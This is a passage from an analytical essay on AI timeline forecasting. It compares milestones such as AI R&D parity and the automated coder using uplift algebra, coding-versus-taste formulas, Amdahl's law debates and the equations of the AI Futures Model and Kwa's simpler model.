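This rule doesn't settle how to treat the grading of new answers. People can do it, but they are often contractors, who keep their jobs in Greenblatt's test. If the company loses both graders and researchers when it gives up AI, but only researchers when it fires its staff, AI looks more valuable and parity comes sooner. Kokotajlo and Lifland let the AI graders stay, which would remove this imbalance.

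How much earlier parity comes depends on how much the researchers would slow down without AI in the training process. If they would keep a fraction f of their pace H, AI working alone has to reach only f × H to achieve parity. If AI's pace doubles every T months, parity comes T × log₂(1/f) months earlier than it would if the researchers kept the AI graders and synthetic data. With a doubling time of six months, parity would come six months earlier if the researchers slowed to half their pace, and about 20 months earlier if they slowed to a tenth.

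The value of f would also change with time. On the first day, any training run that relied on AI graders would stop. A year later, the company might have hired thousands of people to do the grading and recovered much of its speed. Greenblatt allows a brief period of adaptation, to repurpose robots and factories, in another of his milestones, which covers the AI supply chain and the ability to win wars, but he doesn't include one in AI R&D parity. Forecasters who imagine the first week could therefore expect parity earlier than those who imagine the first year.

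Parity can't come before adequacy under any of these readings. Researchers were making progress in 2020 with the AI of 2020, so H would be above zero even if all newer AI disappeared. As long as AI agents working alone would make almost no progress, A is effectively zero and the people are worth more. A dispute about graders and synthetic data could still move the date of parity by many months within the couple of years that Cotra expects between adequacy and parity.

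## Does reaching one milestone imply reaching the other?

Neither milestone guarantees the other. An AI could write code as well as a company's whole engineering staff but be unable to judge which experiments to run. It would be an automated coder but fall far short of AI R&D parity. Another AI could code at half the engineers' pace but choose experiments so well that it needs only half as many. That AI might be as valuable as the company's entire technical staff, even though it couldn't replace the engineers at coding.

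Which milestone is likely to come first depends on how good AI is at coding and at other research work, and on how far strength at one can make up for weakness at the other. People often try to settle the order without this information, by arguing either that coding is only part of research or that fully automating coding is a higher standard than parity.

### One scale for all the definitions

As before, let H be the output of people without AI, A the output of AI without people, and B the output of both together. Uplift is u = B/H. Let r = A/B be the share of the joint output that would remain if the people left. The forecasters don't write their definitions this way, and the algebra below is an illustration that isn't taken from any of their models.

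Multiplying the two ratios gives r × u = A/H, so AI reaches parity when r × u is at least 1, which means r is at least 1/u. Cotra's other thresholds depend on r alone. Adequacy requires r to be above zero, and supremacy requires it to be above 1. Full automation requires an r of 0.75 by her definition and about 0.95 by Greenblatt's. The table gives the share of joint output that AI would have to produce by itself to reach parity at three levels of uplift.

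| Threshold | Uplift of 20 | Uplift of 2 | Uplift of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | above 0% | above 0% | above 0% |
| Parity | 5% | 50% | 83% |
| Full automation (Cotra) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Full automation (Greenblatt) | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Supremacy | above 100% | above 100% | above 100% |

Parity is usually easier to reach than full automation. But it is harder to reach than Cotra's version of full automation when uplift is below about 1.33, and harder than Greenblatt's when uplift is below about 1.05.

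High uplift lowers the share of present output that AI must produce on its own to reach parity, but it doesn't mean AI can produce that share. In the farming example from Planned Obsolescence, uplift is above 10, so machines working alone could reach parity with less than a tenth of present yields. They would produce nothing, however.

For coding, Lifland and colleagues reported in August 2026 that Kokotajlo expected an uplift of about 20 when the automated coder arrives. At that point A equals H, so AI alone would produce 5% of the coding output that AI and the engineers produce together. The group's full model gives an uplift of 32, or a share of about 3%. On these figures, dismissing the engineers when the automated coder arrives would cut the company's coding output by at least 95%. Kokotajlo chose a lower figure than the model's because the model ignores that AI can do some tasks, but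 less efficiently than people. An AI that can do the last few tasks inefficiently can replace the engineers sooner, when it has sped up the rest of the work by less.

Uplift in research as a whole would be much lower. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and AI helps only with coding, then by Kwa's simplest formula, 20 times as much code makes them about 4.5 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula for the pace of R&D, research would then go about 2.3 times as fast with the same computing power. To reach parity, AI alone would have to maintain about 44% of that pace.

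The 5% requirement in coding is not necessarily easier to meet than the 44% requirement in research, because the two are shares of different totals. Each share equals what people could do without AI, and the figure for coding is low only because engineers and AI together would produce so much code. The order of the milestones depends on how AI alone compares with people alone in each kind of work.

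### Coding is part of research

AI could match people at AI research overall before it matches them at coding, if it were enough better at other parts of the research to make up the difference. It would still need to code well enough to do the research at all. This undercuts the usual argument for expecting the automated coder first, which is that AI can't match people at research until it matches them at every part of it, including coding.

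AI research also requires some code, so an AI that couldn't write it couldn't do research alone. In Cotra's terms, parity in research implies only adequacy in coding, while the automated coder milestone requires parity in coding.

A simple formula shows how the order could go either way. Suppose that

research = coding^a × taste^(1−a),

where a is the weight of coding. Set both coding and taste to 1 for the company's staff working without AI. If a is 0.5, research output is the square root of coding times taste. Kwa uses the same kind of formula and also gives coding a weight of 0.5, which was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. His other factor is everything a researcher does apart from coding, which is broader than taste.

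If the human level of both coding and taste is set to 1, an AI becomes an automated coder once its coding reaches 1, and it reaches parity once its coding times its taste reaches 1. An AI with a quarter of the human level of taste must code at four times the human level to reach parity, so it becomes an automated coder first. If its taste is twice the human level, it needs only half the human level of coding, so it reaches parity first.

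Both levels of taste are within the range of human researchers. The AI Futures Project measures research taste by the value of each experiment a researcher selects, and by August 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo both estimated that a company's best researcher has about four times the taste of its median one. Measured in ratios, an AI with a quarter of the median researcher's taste would therefore be as far below the median as the best researcher is above it, and an AI with twice the median taste would be halfway from the median to the best.

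In this formula, the order depends only on AI's taste when its coding reaches 1. If its taste is still below 1, the automated coder comes first, and if its taste is already above 1, parity has come first. Changing the weight of coding changes the gap between the milestones but not their order. With a quarter of human taste, AI would have to code at 16 times the human level to reach parity if coding had a weight of one third, but at only twice the human level if it had a weight of two thirds.

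If AI's coding pace doubled every six months while its taste stayed at a quarter, parity would come two years after the automated coder in the first case and six months after in the second. With equal weights, it would take a year, or six months if taste also doubled every six months.

Kokotajlo's model settings in December 2025 put the two milestones close together by this rule. They gave a median of late 2029 for the automated coder, and he noted that AI would match the median AI company researcher's taste in May 2030. AI would therefore become an automated coder while its taste was still a little below the median, and would pass parity within months as its taste and coding improved. This result depends on guesses about how quickly taste improves, and the median researcher may be a lower standard than the staff as a whole.

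Greenblatt's chart gives the automated coder a higher probability than parity in every year, but this is also compatible with some chance that parity comes first. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance that the automated coder arrives in 2028 and parity in 2030, and a 20% chance that parity arrives in 2029 and the automated coder in 2030. The automated coder is then more likely than parity to have arrived by the end of 2028 (80% to 0%) and by the end of 2029 (80% to 20%), even though the forecaster sees a 20% chance that parity comes first.

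### Can faster coding make up for poor judgement?

The formula assumes that enough coding can compensate for any shortage of taste. For example, an AI that can't tell which of ten analyses matters can run all ten. In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt reports that this approach worked to some extent when he tried to automate safety research. He made up for AI's poor judgement by having it complete projects much more thoroughly, which in effect meant doing more low-value work.

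He also thinks that much AI progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste would speed it up considerably. As an extreme case, he imagines AI that does easily checked programming tasks a trillion times as cheaply and quickly as people but is otherwise no better than the AI of early 2026. He expects that it would massively accelerate AI research, probably in a very different way from how progress happens now.

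But this works only while each attempt takes little time and compute. A company can test ten versions of a small program overnight, but it can't do ten full-scale training runs to find out which was worthwhile. Greenblatt argues that using expensive resources more efficiently than top human experts amounts to having research taste at least as good as theirs. He also expects the fast, mediocre engineers to still need people for ideas and some of the judgement. They could therefore produce a large uplift while r stayed close to zero.

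Suppose instead that every project needs a fixed amount of judgement and a fixed amount of coding, and that people take six months for each. An AI with a quarter of human taste needs 24 months for the judgement, so it can't match the people's total of 12 months even if it codes instantly. An AI with three quarters of human taste needs eight months for the judgement. That leaves four months for the coding, so it has to code 1.5 times as fast as people.

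It would be harder still if the AI couldn't use the time it saves on coding to think for longer, or if thinking for longer didn't improve its choices. Its weaker ability would then determine how fast the research goes. The table shows how well AI would have to code to reach parity in each of the three cases, with the human level as 1.

| AI's taste (human level = 1) | Extra code can replace judgement | Fixed amounts of each, but saved time is transferable | Weaker ability sets the pace |
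|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | impossible | impossible |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.5 | impossible |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |

If the weaker ability sets the pace, parity can't come before the automated coder, so the argument that coding must come first is correct. In the other two cases, parity comes first if AI's taste is above the human level while its coding is still below it. When AI's taste is weaker than its coding, the automated coder comes first in all three cases, and parity may not come until taste improves.

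Kwa uses evidence from Anthropic to rule out the case in which research needs fixed amounts of code and judgement and researchers can move time between the two. He also estimates how easily one can replace the other, measured by the elasticity of substitution. This is 0 when research needs them in fixed proportions and 1 in the square-root formula, and Kwa thinks it is at least 0.5 for Anthropic's researchers. At 0.5, they could have produced eight times as much code only by coding about 23 times as fast while spending 17% of their time on it. He doubts that the speedup was that large or the share of time that small.

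Even at 0.5, faster coding can only partly compensate for poor judgement. If Kwa's formula also applied to AI working alone, an AI with a quarter of human taste could never quite reach parity, however fast it coded. The formula may not apply, since he was studying people who still supplied the judgement themselves.

Using one number for taste and another for coding also hides gaps in what AI can do. An AI might have better taste than most people on average and be excellent at choosing small experiments, yet make almost no progress alone because it never notices when a large training run has gone wrong. This gap would block parity but not the automated coder, because the researchers who remain in the coding test could watch the training runs. A gap in coding could block both milestones, because if AI couldn't repair some essential piece of software, the company would have nobody to repair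 it in either test.

Greenblatt's experience suggests that gaps in judgement may last longer. On programming tasks whose results are easy to check, AI can write its own tests and keep correcting its work until it passes, so a bad decision rarely ruins the result. On many other tasks, he finds that AI makes rather foolish mistakes and struggles to recognise them. If he is right, a possible blocking gap is a reason to expect the automated coder first.

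The two abilities also overlap, because writing software well requires judgement. Greenblatt says that taste in software engineering is often the main obstacle when he gives AI a loosely specified programming task. An AI with very poor judgement might fail as an automated coder. When early results suggested that AI had matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers, Halstead took this as evidence that human-level coding was also nearer. If coding and taste improve together, a long gap between the milestones is less likely, whichever comes first.

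### Is "full automation" the stricter standard?

The argument that parity comes first relies on the AI Futures Project's phrase "full automation of coding". This argument may have prompted the reader's question about Greenblatt's chart.

The argument would be good if "full automation" of coding were defined the way Cotra and Greenblatt define it for research. AI alone would then have to produce 75% or 95% as much code as people and AI produce together. With an uplift of 20, it would have to code 15 or 19 times as fast as people without AI. By the square-root formula, an AI that coded 15 times as fast as people would reach parity with only a fifteenth of their research taste, so parity would probably have come before full automation of coding.

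But the automated coder milestone is also a parity test, limited to coding. With an uplift of 20, the company needs AI to maintain 5% of the joint output, not 75%.

The argument is much stronger for the superhuman coder. Its requirements are equivalent to having 27,000 times as many workers, or to coding about 164 times as fast if a speedup is worth its square in workers. Under the square-root formula, such an AI would reach parity with less than a hundredth of human taste. It would need slightly more than half of human taste if every project required fixed amounts of coding and judgement, and the AI could use the time it saved on one for the other.

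Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the first superhuman coder would have better research taste than most researchers at a leading AI company. If so, it would be past parity in either case, and anyone still thinking of the 2025 milestone has good reason to expect parity first. The definitions alone don't guarantee this order, because an AI with no research taste could still qualify as a superhuman coder. A company with such an AI would have an automated coder but might make no research progress without people.

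The superhuman AI researcher milestone comes much closer to implying both of the others. To reach it, an AI must also qualify as an automated coder. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues described the milestone as roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's top human researchers working without AI. Any real company's researchers are weaker than that team, so a company that prefers AI to the team should also prefer it to its own staff.

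### Who stays to direct the AI?

The coding test removes the engineers but keeps the researchers, who can choose good tasks for the AI and notice when something goes wrong. The parity test removes everyone who can program or has done machine-learning research. An AI may code worse without their help, so the formulas above, which use the same coding figure for both tests, may make parity look easier to reach than it is.

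Greenblatt gave AI agents two programming projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years. Before the agents started, he spent an hour or two writing guidance on what to pursue, which measures of success to use and which infrastructure to work with. Later he had to remind them which measures mattered most, tell them to keep going when they stopped too early, and get them to clean up their code. He thought the agents completed 3 to 12 months of useful work.

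If a company laid off its engineers, a researcher could still write guidance and reminders for the AI, as Greenblatt did. In the parity test, the AI would have to write them itself. Greenblatt says that even in these projects, where the AI could easily check its own work, it often made somewhat bad choices about priorities. These choices did little damage because the agents could keep revising the software, but a bad choice about an expensive experiment could waste months of computing time.

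Suppose an AI codes at the human level when researchers direct it but at half that level when it directs itself. It would count as an automated coder, but by the square-root formula it would need twice the staff's research taste to reach parity. If it coded just as well when directing itself, matching their taste would be enough. The automated coder could therefore come first even if AI were already somewhat better than people at choosing experiments.

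Human direction can also slow AI down. If agents finish an experiment in the evening and wait until morning for someone to approve the next one, they may get more done alone. But Cotra expects people to still do some subtasks better than AI when it reaches parity. If directing research is one of them, losing the researchers would slow AI down more than waiting for them does.

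## How do timeline models put the milestones in sequence?

The order of the milestones depends on how good AI's judgement is when its coding catches up with people's, so a forecaster who wants to date both has to project both coding ability and judgement. Timeline models do this with equations, which forecasters run many times with different guesses for the uncertain quantities. The resulting order is evidence about AI only if the same equations could have given the opposite order.

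None of the main models gives a date for parity. They date the superhuman coder or the automated coder, and some also date the superhuman AI researcher, so a reader has to work out from the equations where parity would fall.

### Extending a trend to the superhuman coder

The simpler of the two methods in AI 2027's timelines forecast estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive by extrapolating the growth of time horizons. Lifland started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is an 80,000-fold increase, or about 16.3 doublings. He put the doubling time at 4.5 months, so if it stayed constant, the increase would take just over six years.

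But Lifland gave the steady trend a probability of only 45%. He gave another 45% to a trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the last 10% to one in which each takes 10% more. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as its predecessor, n doublings take

T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d) months.

If each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before (d = 0.9), the 16.3 doublings take about three years, compared with 14 years if d is 1.1. At 0.9, even infinitely many doublings would take only 45 months, so it hardly matters whether a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten years or a thousand. The case for a d below 1 is that, for people, a two-month project doesn't seem much harder than a one-month project, while a two-day task seems a bigger step up from a one-day task. Lifland and Jurkovic weren't sure that this carries over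 to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

The method then adds about four months for AI to become fast and cheap enough to meet the 30-fold requirements, and subtracts about one month because companies may have better models in-house than they have released. It also shortens the whole period to account for AI's growing help with research.

The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring, and estimates when AI will score about as well as the best human engineers. It then adds the time needed to close each of the remaining gaps, such as handling huge codebases and working from vague instructions. Lifland's medians for these gaps add up to about 42 months of progress at the 2024 rate, Jurkovic's to 33 and the FutureSearch forecasters' to 75. These totals are approximate because medians of lopsided estimates don't add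 exactly. The forecasters chose the order of the steps themselves, making each strictly harder than the previous one so that none could take negative time, and used the calculation only to estimate how long each step would take.

Both methods are sensitive to how much AI speeds up research before the superhuman coder arrives. Suppose AI now makes research 1.1 times as fast and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. The forecasters meant only the part of the multiplier above 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point. Their code mistakenly applied exponential growth to the whole multiplier, which gives 3.06. According to a correction from December 2025, the mistake moved the median forecast for the superhuman coder by about nine months.

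### The stages after coding

Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast starts where the timelines forecast ends. For each later stage, they estimated how long people would need without AI help or growth in computing power, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the work. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critical essay on the forecast, collects the median figures, which appear in the first three columns below. The last column is an illustrative calculation that assumes the speed-up grows exponentially as the work of each stage proceeds.

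| Stage | Time needed without AI | Speed-up from AI, start to end | Resulting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 to 25 | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 2 months |

A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than the best human at AI research. The speed-ups reduce more than a century of human work to less than a year, so the result depends mostly on their size.

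The 3.4 years in the first row come from a 15% chance that the stage takes no time and an 85% chance of a wait with a median of four years. The 15% is the chance that whatever produces a superhuman coder also produces a superhuman researcher, perhaps with a little extra work. In the forecast, the two can therefore arrive together, but the researcher can't arrive first because the wait can't be negative.

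This is reasonable, because the best researcher's job includes getting experiments to run, and an AI could hardly do that job 30 times as fast without also being a superb coder. But it means the order of these two milestones follows from their definitions and is not evidence of which ability AI will acquire first. Parity could come before or after the superhuman coder. If the first superhuman coder has as much research taste as Lifland and Jurkovic guessed, the company will have passed parity before the period covered by the table's first row.

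### Does the slowest task limit the speed-up?

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the maximum speed-up of a process when only part of it becomes faster. If AI cuts the time for a fraction f of the work to almost nothing and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by at most 1/(1 − f). For a 5-fold speed-up, no more than 20% of the work can stay at its old pace. The limit is 4% for a 25-fold speed-up and 0.05%, or one hour in a working year, for the 2,000-fold speed-up at the end of the takeoff forecast.

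*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues that AI research is unlikely to come anywhere near this. Besides designing and running experiments, companies collect and clean data, build evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. The critique notes that engineers often run into Amdahl's law even when they try to make a system only twice as fast.

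Kokotajlo and Lifland had already considered a version of this objection. They imagined an AI that is very good at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out, which takes half of researchers' time. They argued that research could still go more than twice as fast, because each experiment would be worth more. The critic accepted that this works when progress is the product of two factors, but argued that AI research has many more parts, and that better choices can't make up for a delay in every one of them. The critic also expected AI to learn to carry out experiments long before it learned to choose them well. If so, an AI company would have a superhuman coder for some time before AI's judgement was good enough to make up for the remaining bottlenecks.

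Greenblatt replied that the objection misreads the milestones. He takes each one to depend on AI's weakest relevant skill. A superhuman coder has to outdo research engineers at every engineering task, including any that would otherwise slow the rest, and a superhuman AI researcher has to outdo human researchers at every research task.

Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, and AI is superhuman at 190 of them but no help with the other ten, which take up 1% of the work. Research can then go at most 100 times as fast. But this AI isn't a superhuman AI researcher, because those ten activities are essential. If it only matched people's quality on those ten but did them 30 times as fast, the limit would rise to 3,000 times the original speed.

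*Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* accepts this reading and withdraws the critic's claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each milestone. It adds that a milestone should take longer to reach if it requires AI to have no serious weakness, because the slowest task then delays the milestone itself rather than the progress after it.

Lifland similarly expected AI to automate coding not much earlier than fuzzier skills, because even pure programming projects are vague and hard to check along the way when they take months. On this view, a stricter definition of the coding milestone narrows the gap between it and the research milestones.

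Greenblatt's reply doesn't resolve the objection for the stage between coding and research. A superhuman coder has no serious weakness in engineering, but by definition people still choose the experiments. If coding takes half of researchers' time and nothing else gets faster, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 2, but the takeoff forecast uses a speed-up of 5 for a superhuman coder. A speed-up of 5 makes sense only if the AI also has good research taste, or if running many more experiments can make up for choosing them less well.

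The reply also fits the automated coder less well than the superhuman coder, because an automated coder can be far slower than people at some tasks. A company with one may therefore still have a slow task in its coding work, and would want to keep its engineers to do it.

The critic still found the highest speed-ups hard to believe. One commenter imagined the reverse case, a company with as many chips as OpenAI but only 300 employees of ordinary ability who think and type a hundred times as slowly. The commenter argued that this company would surely progress much more slowly, so faster and better researchers should be able to speed progress up by a lot. The critic replied that this argument leaves out the parts of building a model other than thinking about algorithms, writing code and analysing data. The exchange ended without agreement, largely because nobody in it could point to a full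 list of those parts.

### How does the AI Futures Model work?

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its chain of separate stages with one set of equations. The milestones are now points on continuous curves. The model still has three stages (automating coding, automating research taste and the feedback loop that follows), but the same equations apply in all of them.

Everything else depends on effective compute (E), which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency (S). As E rises, AI gets better at coding and at choosing experiments. Both improvements make research more productive, which raises S and therefore E.

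**Coding labour.** The model divides coding into many tasks. AI can do nothing on a task until E reaches the level the task requires, and after that it becomes steadily more efficient at it. The labour that goes into task i is

Gᵢ = Lᵢ + ηᵢ × Cᵢ

where Lᵢ is human labour, Cᵢ is the compute given to AI coders and ηᵢ is how much labour each unit of that compute provides. The company assigns its people and chips to tasks in the most productive way. The model then combines the tasks into a single amount of coding labour:

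coding labour = (average of Gᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −2.

A negative ρ means that extra work on one task is a poor substitute for missing work on another. Suppose AI can do half of the tasks with almost no human labour. If the engineers stay where they are, coding labour rises to only about 1.4 times its original level. If they all move to the other half, it rises to 2.8 times, compared with 2 times under Amdahl's law.

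The model takes the square root of the result because work is hard to divide among many coders. Four times as much labour therefore gets an experiment written only twice as fast.

**Experiments.** Running experiments takes both code and chips. With W for coding labour after the square root and K for the compute available for experiments, raised to the power 0.65 because extra chips also bring diminishing returns, the rate of experiments is

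X = (a × K^r + (1 − a) × W^r)^(1/r), with r ≈ −0.15.

The constant a sets the weight of compute. Because r is below zero, a fixed number of chips limits how much faster coding can speed up research. The forecasters are very unsure about that limit. Their 90% range for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour runs from 2-fold to about 200-fold.

**Taste and progress.** The value of the research is the rate of experiments multiplied by research taste, T. Software then improves according to

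growth of S per unit of time = T × X × S^(1 − β)

where β measures how much harder further improvements become as software gets better. The model gives one researcher in a thousand 3.7 times the taste of the median one, and AI's taste rises as a power of effective compute. Once AI has better taste than a given researcher, it takes over that researcher's choices, and T is the average over everyone who is left and the AI. AI therefore adds little at first, when it replaces only the weakest judges of experiments, and much more when it overtakes most of the staff.

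The first stage ends with the automated coder. Since ρ is negative, an AI working alone produces no coding labour if there is any task it can't do, so it can't replace the engineers until it can do every task. The share of tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, which the forecasters set to level off at 105% by default. If it levelled off at exactly 100%, AI would get ever closer to automating all coding tasks but never finish.

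In the second stage, AI's research taste rises to that of the top human researcher. How long this takes depends on how good its taste is at the start, how quickly it improves and how much the automated coders speed up research. By this stage, further gains in coding matter less and less because a shortage of chips holds up experiments.

The third stage depends mainly on two of the quantities above, m and β. If compute and coding stay fixed and AI's taste grows in proportion to S^m, the equation for progress makes the growth rate of S proportional to S^(m − β). If m is greater than β, each improvement in software makes the next one come sooner, and progress accelerates without any new chips. If β is greater, progress slows until more compute arrives. At Lifland's median settings in December 2025, each doubling of the speed-up would have taken about 20% longer than the one before, but the doublings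 became shorter in 38% of his simulations.

With Lifland's median settings, these equations put the superhuman coder about five years later than the 2025 method had. The forecasters attributed two of those years to a lower estimate of how much AI would help before the milestone, partly because the older model did not account for improvements getting harder to find. They attributed another year to counting the chips that experiments need.

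### Could the model put the researcher before the coder?

The model can't produce a superhuman AI researcher before an automated coder, because a superhuman AI researcher must also qualify as an automated coder.

The equations themselves allow AI's research taste to pass that of the best human while AI still can't do some coding tasks, because coding and taste follow separate curves. The AI Futures Project notes that the second stage goes faster if AI is better at taste relative to coding. If AI's taste is already good enough when that stage begins, the stage takes no time and both milestones get the same date. The dates then don't show that AI learned to judge research before it learned to code.

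Parity comes first if AI's taste is above the staff's average when its coding catches up with theirs, as in the simple formula that multiplies coding by taste. The values of ρ, r and a don't change this, because they affect AI and the staff equally if both have the same chips for experiments. With the model's spread of human ability, the average is only about a tenth higher than the median, so parity would come first even if AI's taste were only slightly better than the median researcher's.

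A simple average may be too low a standard, because the best researchers also set directions for others. The forecasters meant to try a different way of combining people's taste but ran out of time. The model also leaves out the possibility that people and AI would choose better experiments together than either would alone.

Forecasters enter AI's taste at the time of the automated coder as one of the model's inputs. Parity comes first if that value is above the staff average, and the automated coder comes first if it is lower. When Kokotajlo checked the model with his own settings, AI had the same taste as the median researcher when it made coding about ten times as fast, which sounded about right to him. The model can show how long the gap between the milestones would be for a given guess about taste, but its output isn't evidence for that guess.

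Changing the forecast for the automated coder moves both milestones but leaves their order the same. The forecasters specify how good AI's research taste is at the capability level where it becomes an automated coder, so a change that makes this level harder to reach also delays the improvement in taste.

### A model with one curve

Thomas Kwa thought the AI Futures Model was too complicated. It has 33 parameters, and he found it extremely sensitive to the parameter that sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, he reports that changing this parameter alone could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

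The parameter plays the same role as d in the 2025 method, where raising or lowering d by 10% made the difference between three years and 14. Kokotajlo's own test showed a smaller but still large effect, with the automated coder forecast to arrive five years later when he replaced his accelerating trend with a steady one and kept his other settings. Kwa suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the parameter precisely. For instance, the meaning of a three-year horizon is unclear because someone working on a three-year project would normally get advice from a manager along the way.

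Kwa's own model has eight parameters and leaves out time horizons. He doesn't separate coding from research taste. He regards the simpler kinds of taste as continuous with the planning that goes into coding, and he ignores the more advanced kinds. A single fraction, f, gives the share of AI research that AI can do:

f = σ(v × (log E − log E₅₀))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the work, and v is how quickly extra capability turns into extra automation. Software improves according to

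growth of S per unit of time = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

where L is human labour, C is compute, and α and ζ set how much each contributes. Dividing L by 1 − f is Amdahl's law. People do only the work that AI can't, and the work that AI can do never holds them up.

A rough calculation helps explain the result. Kwa assumes that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing 5-fold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. With v in the middle of his range, going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 500,000 times as much effective compute, or about five years of growth at that rate. Kwa's full simulations begin with AI doing between a quarter and half of the work, include AI's help with research, and assume slower growth in staff and chips after 2029. Their median date for 99% automation is in 2032, though he gives it as mid-2032 in one place and late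 2032 in another.

Most of Kwa's assumptions are deliberately cautious. Automation never reaches 100%, the model doesn't use time horizons, and no task can replace another. The main exception is that he lets compute substitute for labour without limit, which brings the date forward. Despite the cautious assumptions, the simulations typically give between 300 and 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. Kwa concludes that existing trends would lead to extremely powerful AI even without the full automation of coding or superhuman research taste.

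The model has only one curve, so it can't put coding and research in order. METR's note presents the result as a forecast of the time to either an automated coder or a superhuman AI researcher, without specifying which. Taken literally, the model forecasts neither, because if the company dismisses all its people, L becomes zero and progress stops, even when f is 99%. AI alone never reaches adequacy in this model, let alone parity.

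99% automation means that each researcher gets as much done as 100 did before. To convert this into a date for parity, a forecaster would have to guess how well AI could do the remaining 1% of the work without humans. If AI could do that part at a hundredth of the human staff's pace, it would match them overall, because without AI the staff would also have to spend time on the other 99%.

### Three ways to locate the automated coder

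Kwa expected estimates of uplift to be a better guide than time horizons. Six months later, in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made uplift the main basis of their forecast. They kept the equations of the AI Futures Model but now estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs with three separate methods, or "anchors".

The forecasters use the time-horizon anchor as before, extending the horizon as a function of effective compute until it reaches the length they think an automated coder needs.

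For the revenue anchor, the forecasters guess how much the leading AI developer will be earning when it first builds an automated coder. They then extend the relationship between revenue and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI's results on many benchmarks into one score. Revenue had grown 10-fold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year, so revenue was growing about 10-fold a year. The forecasters expect slower growth from now on and use a median of 5-fold to 7-fold a year. Revenue is an indirect measure of how well AI can code because it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers.

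The uplift anchor makes more use of the model's own equations, which leave three things about coding open: how much AI speeds up engineers today, how the difficulty of coding tasks is distributed, and how capable AI must be to replace the engineers. Forecasters previously used time horizons to set the third. Now they enter today's uplift and its growth rate, and the model calculates the capability level at which AI alone could match people alone, so they no longer have to choose a threshold for the automated coder in advance.

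Each forecaster gives a weight to each anchor, and the model combines the results using those weights. Uplift gets the most weight. Kokotajlo was struck that his three anchors gave almost the same date, since he had guessed the settings before anyone calculated the results. The agreement is some reassurance, but all the guesses came from one person with a settled view of how fast AI is progressing. The group says its members may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

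The revision also changed the later stages. The forecasters now simulate training runs, because a company can't benefit from a better training method until it has trained a new model with it. This makes takeoff somewhat slower. In a quarter of his simulations, Halstead also requires at least six months between the automated coder and AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, to allow for steps in AI research that the equations leave out. This adjustment reflects part of the Amdahl's law objection, but it only guards against extremely fast takeoffs.

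The three anchors help forecasters estimate when the automated coder will arrive, but none of them measures research taste. Whether parity comes before or after the automated coder therefore depends on what the forecaster assumes about taste.

### From twofold to twentyfold

Kokotajlo and his colleagues also offer a much simpler model of uplift, which has three parameters and gives similar dates for the automated coder. It assumes that the gain from AI, measured as uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. The model subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference.

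Kokotajlo's median estimate of present uplift was 2, based partly on staff surveys at Anthropic. He estimated that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months, and he expected uplift to be 20 when the automated coder arrives. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months from August 2026. Uplift would reach 3 after five months, 5 after ten, 9 after 15 and 17 after 20.

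On the same trend, the uplift one year earlier is only about 1.2. This kind of growth is easy to miss at first because a tiny gain is still small after several doublings. The table shows how the answer changes when only one of Kokotajlo's three settings changes.

| Setting | Doublings needed | Months to the automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 |
| Automated coder at an uplift of 32, not 20 | 5.0 | 25 |
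| Present uplift of 1.5, not 2 | 5.2 | 26 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, not 2 | 8.9 | 44 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months, not 5 | 4.2 | 15 |
| Gain doubles every 10 months, not 5 | 4.2 | 42 |

The method's main attraction is that its forecast depends little on the uplift at which AI becomes an automated coder. Raising that threshold from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. The doubling time matters much more, and so does present uplift if it is close to 1. Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for present uplift. He estimated a doubling time of 3.5 months from the Anthropic surveys, after allowing for an unusually strong model, but chose a longer one partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

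In the full model, uplift grows faster than exponentially as the automated coder approaches, because each task that AI takes over lets the engineers concentrate on fewer others. In the equation for coding labour, if AI does a fraction f of the tasks with almost no human labour and the engineers all move to the rest, uplift is 1/(1 − f)^1.5. It is 2.8 when AI has taken over half of the tasks, 8 at three quarters and 32 at nine tenths.

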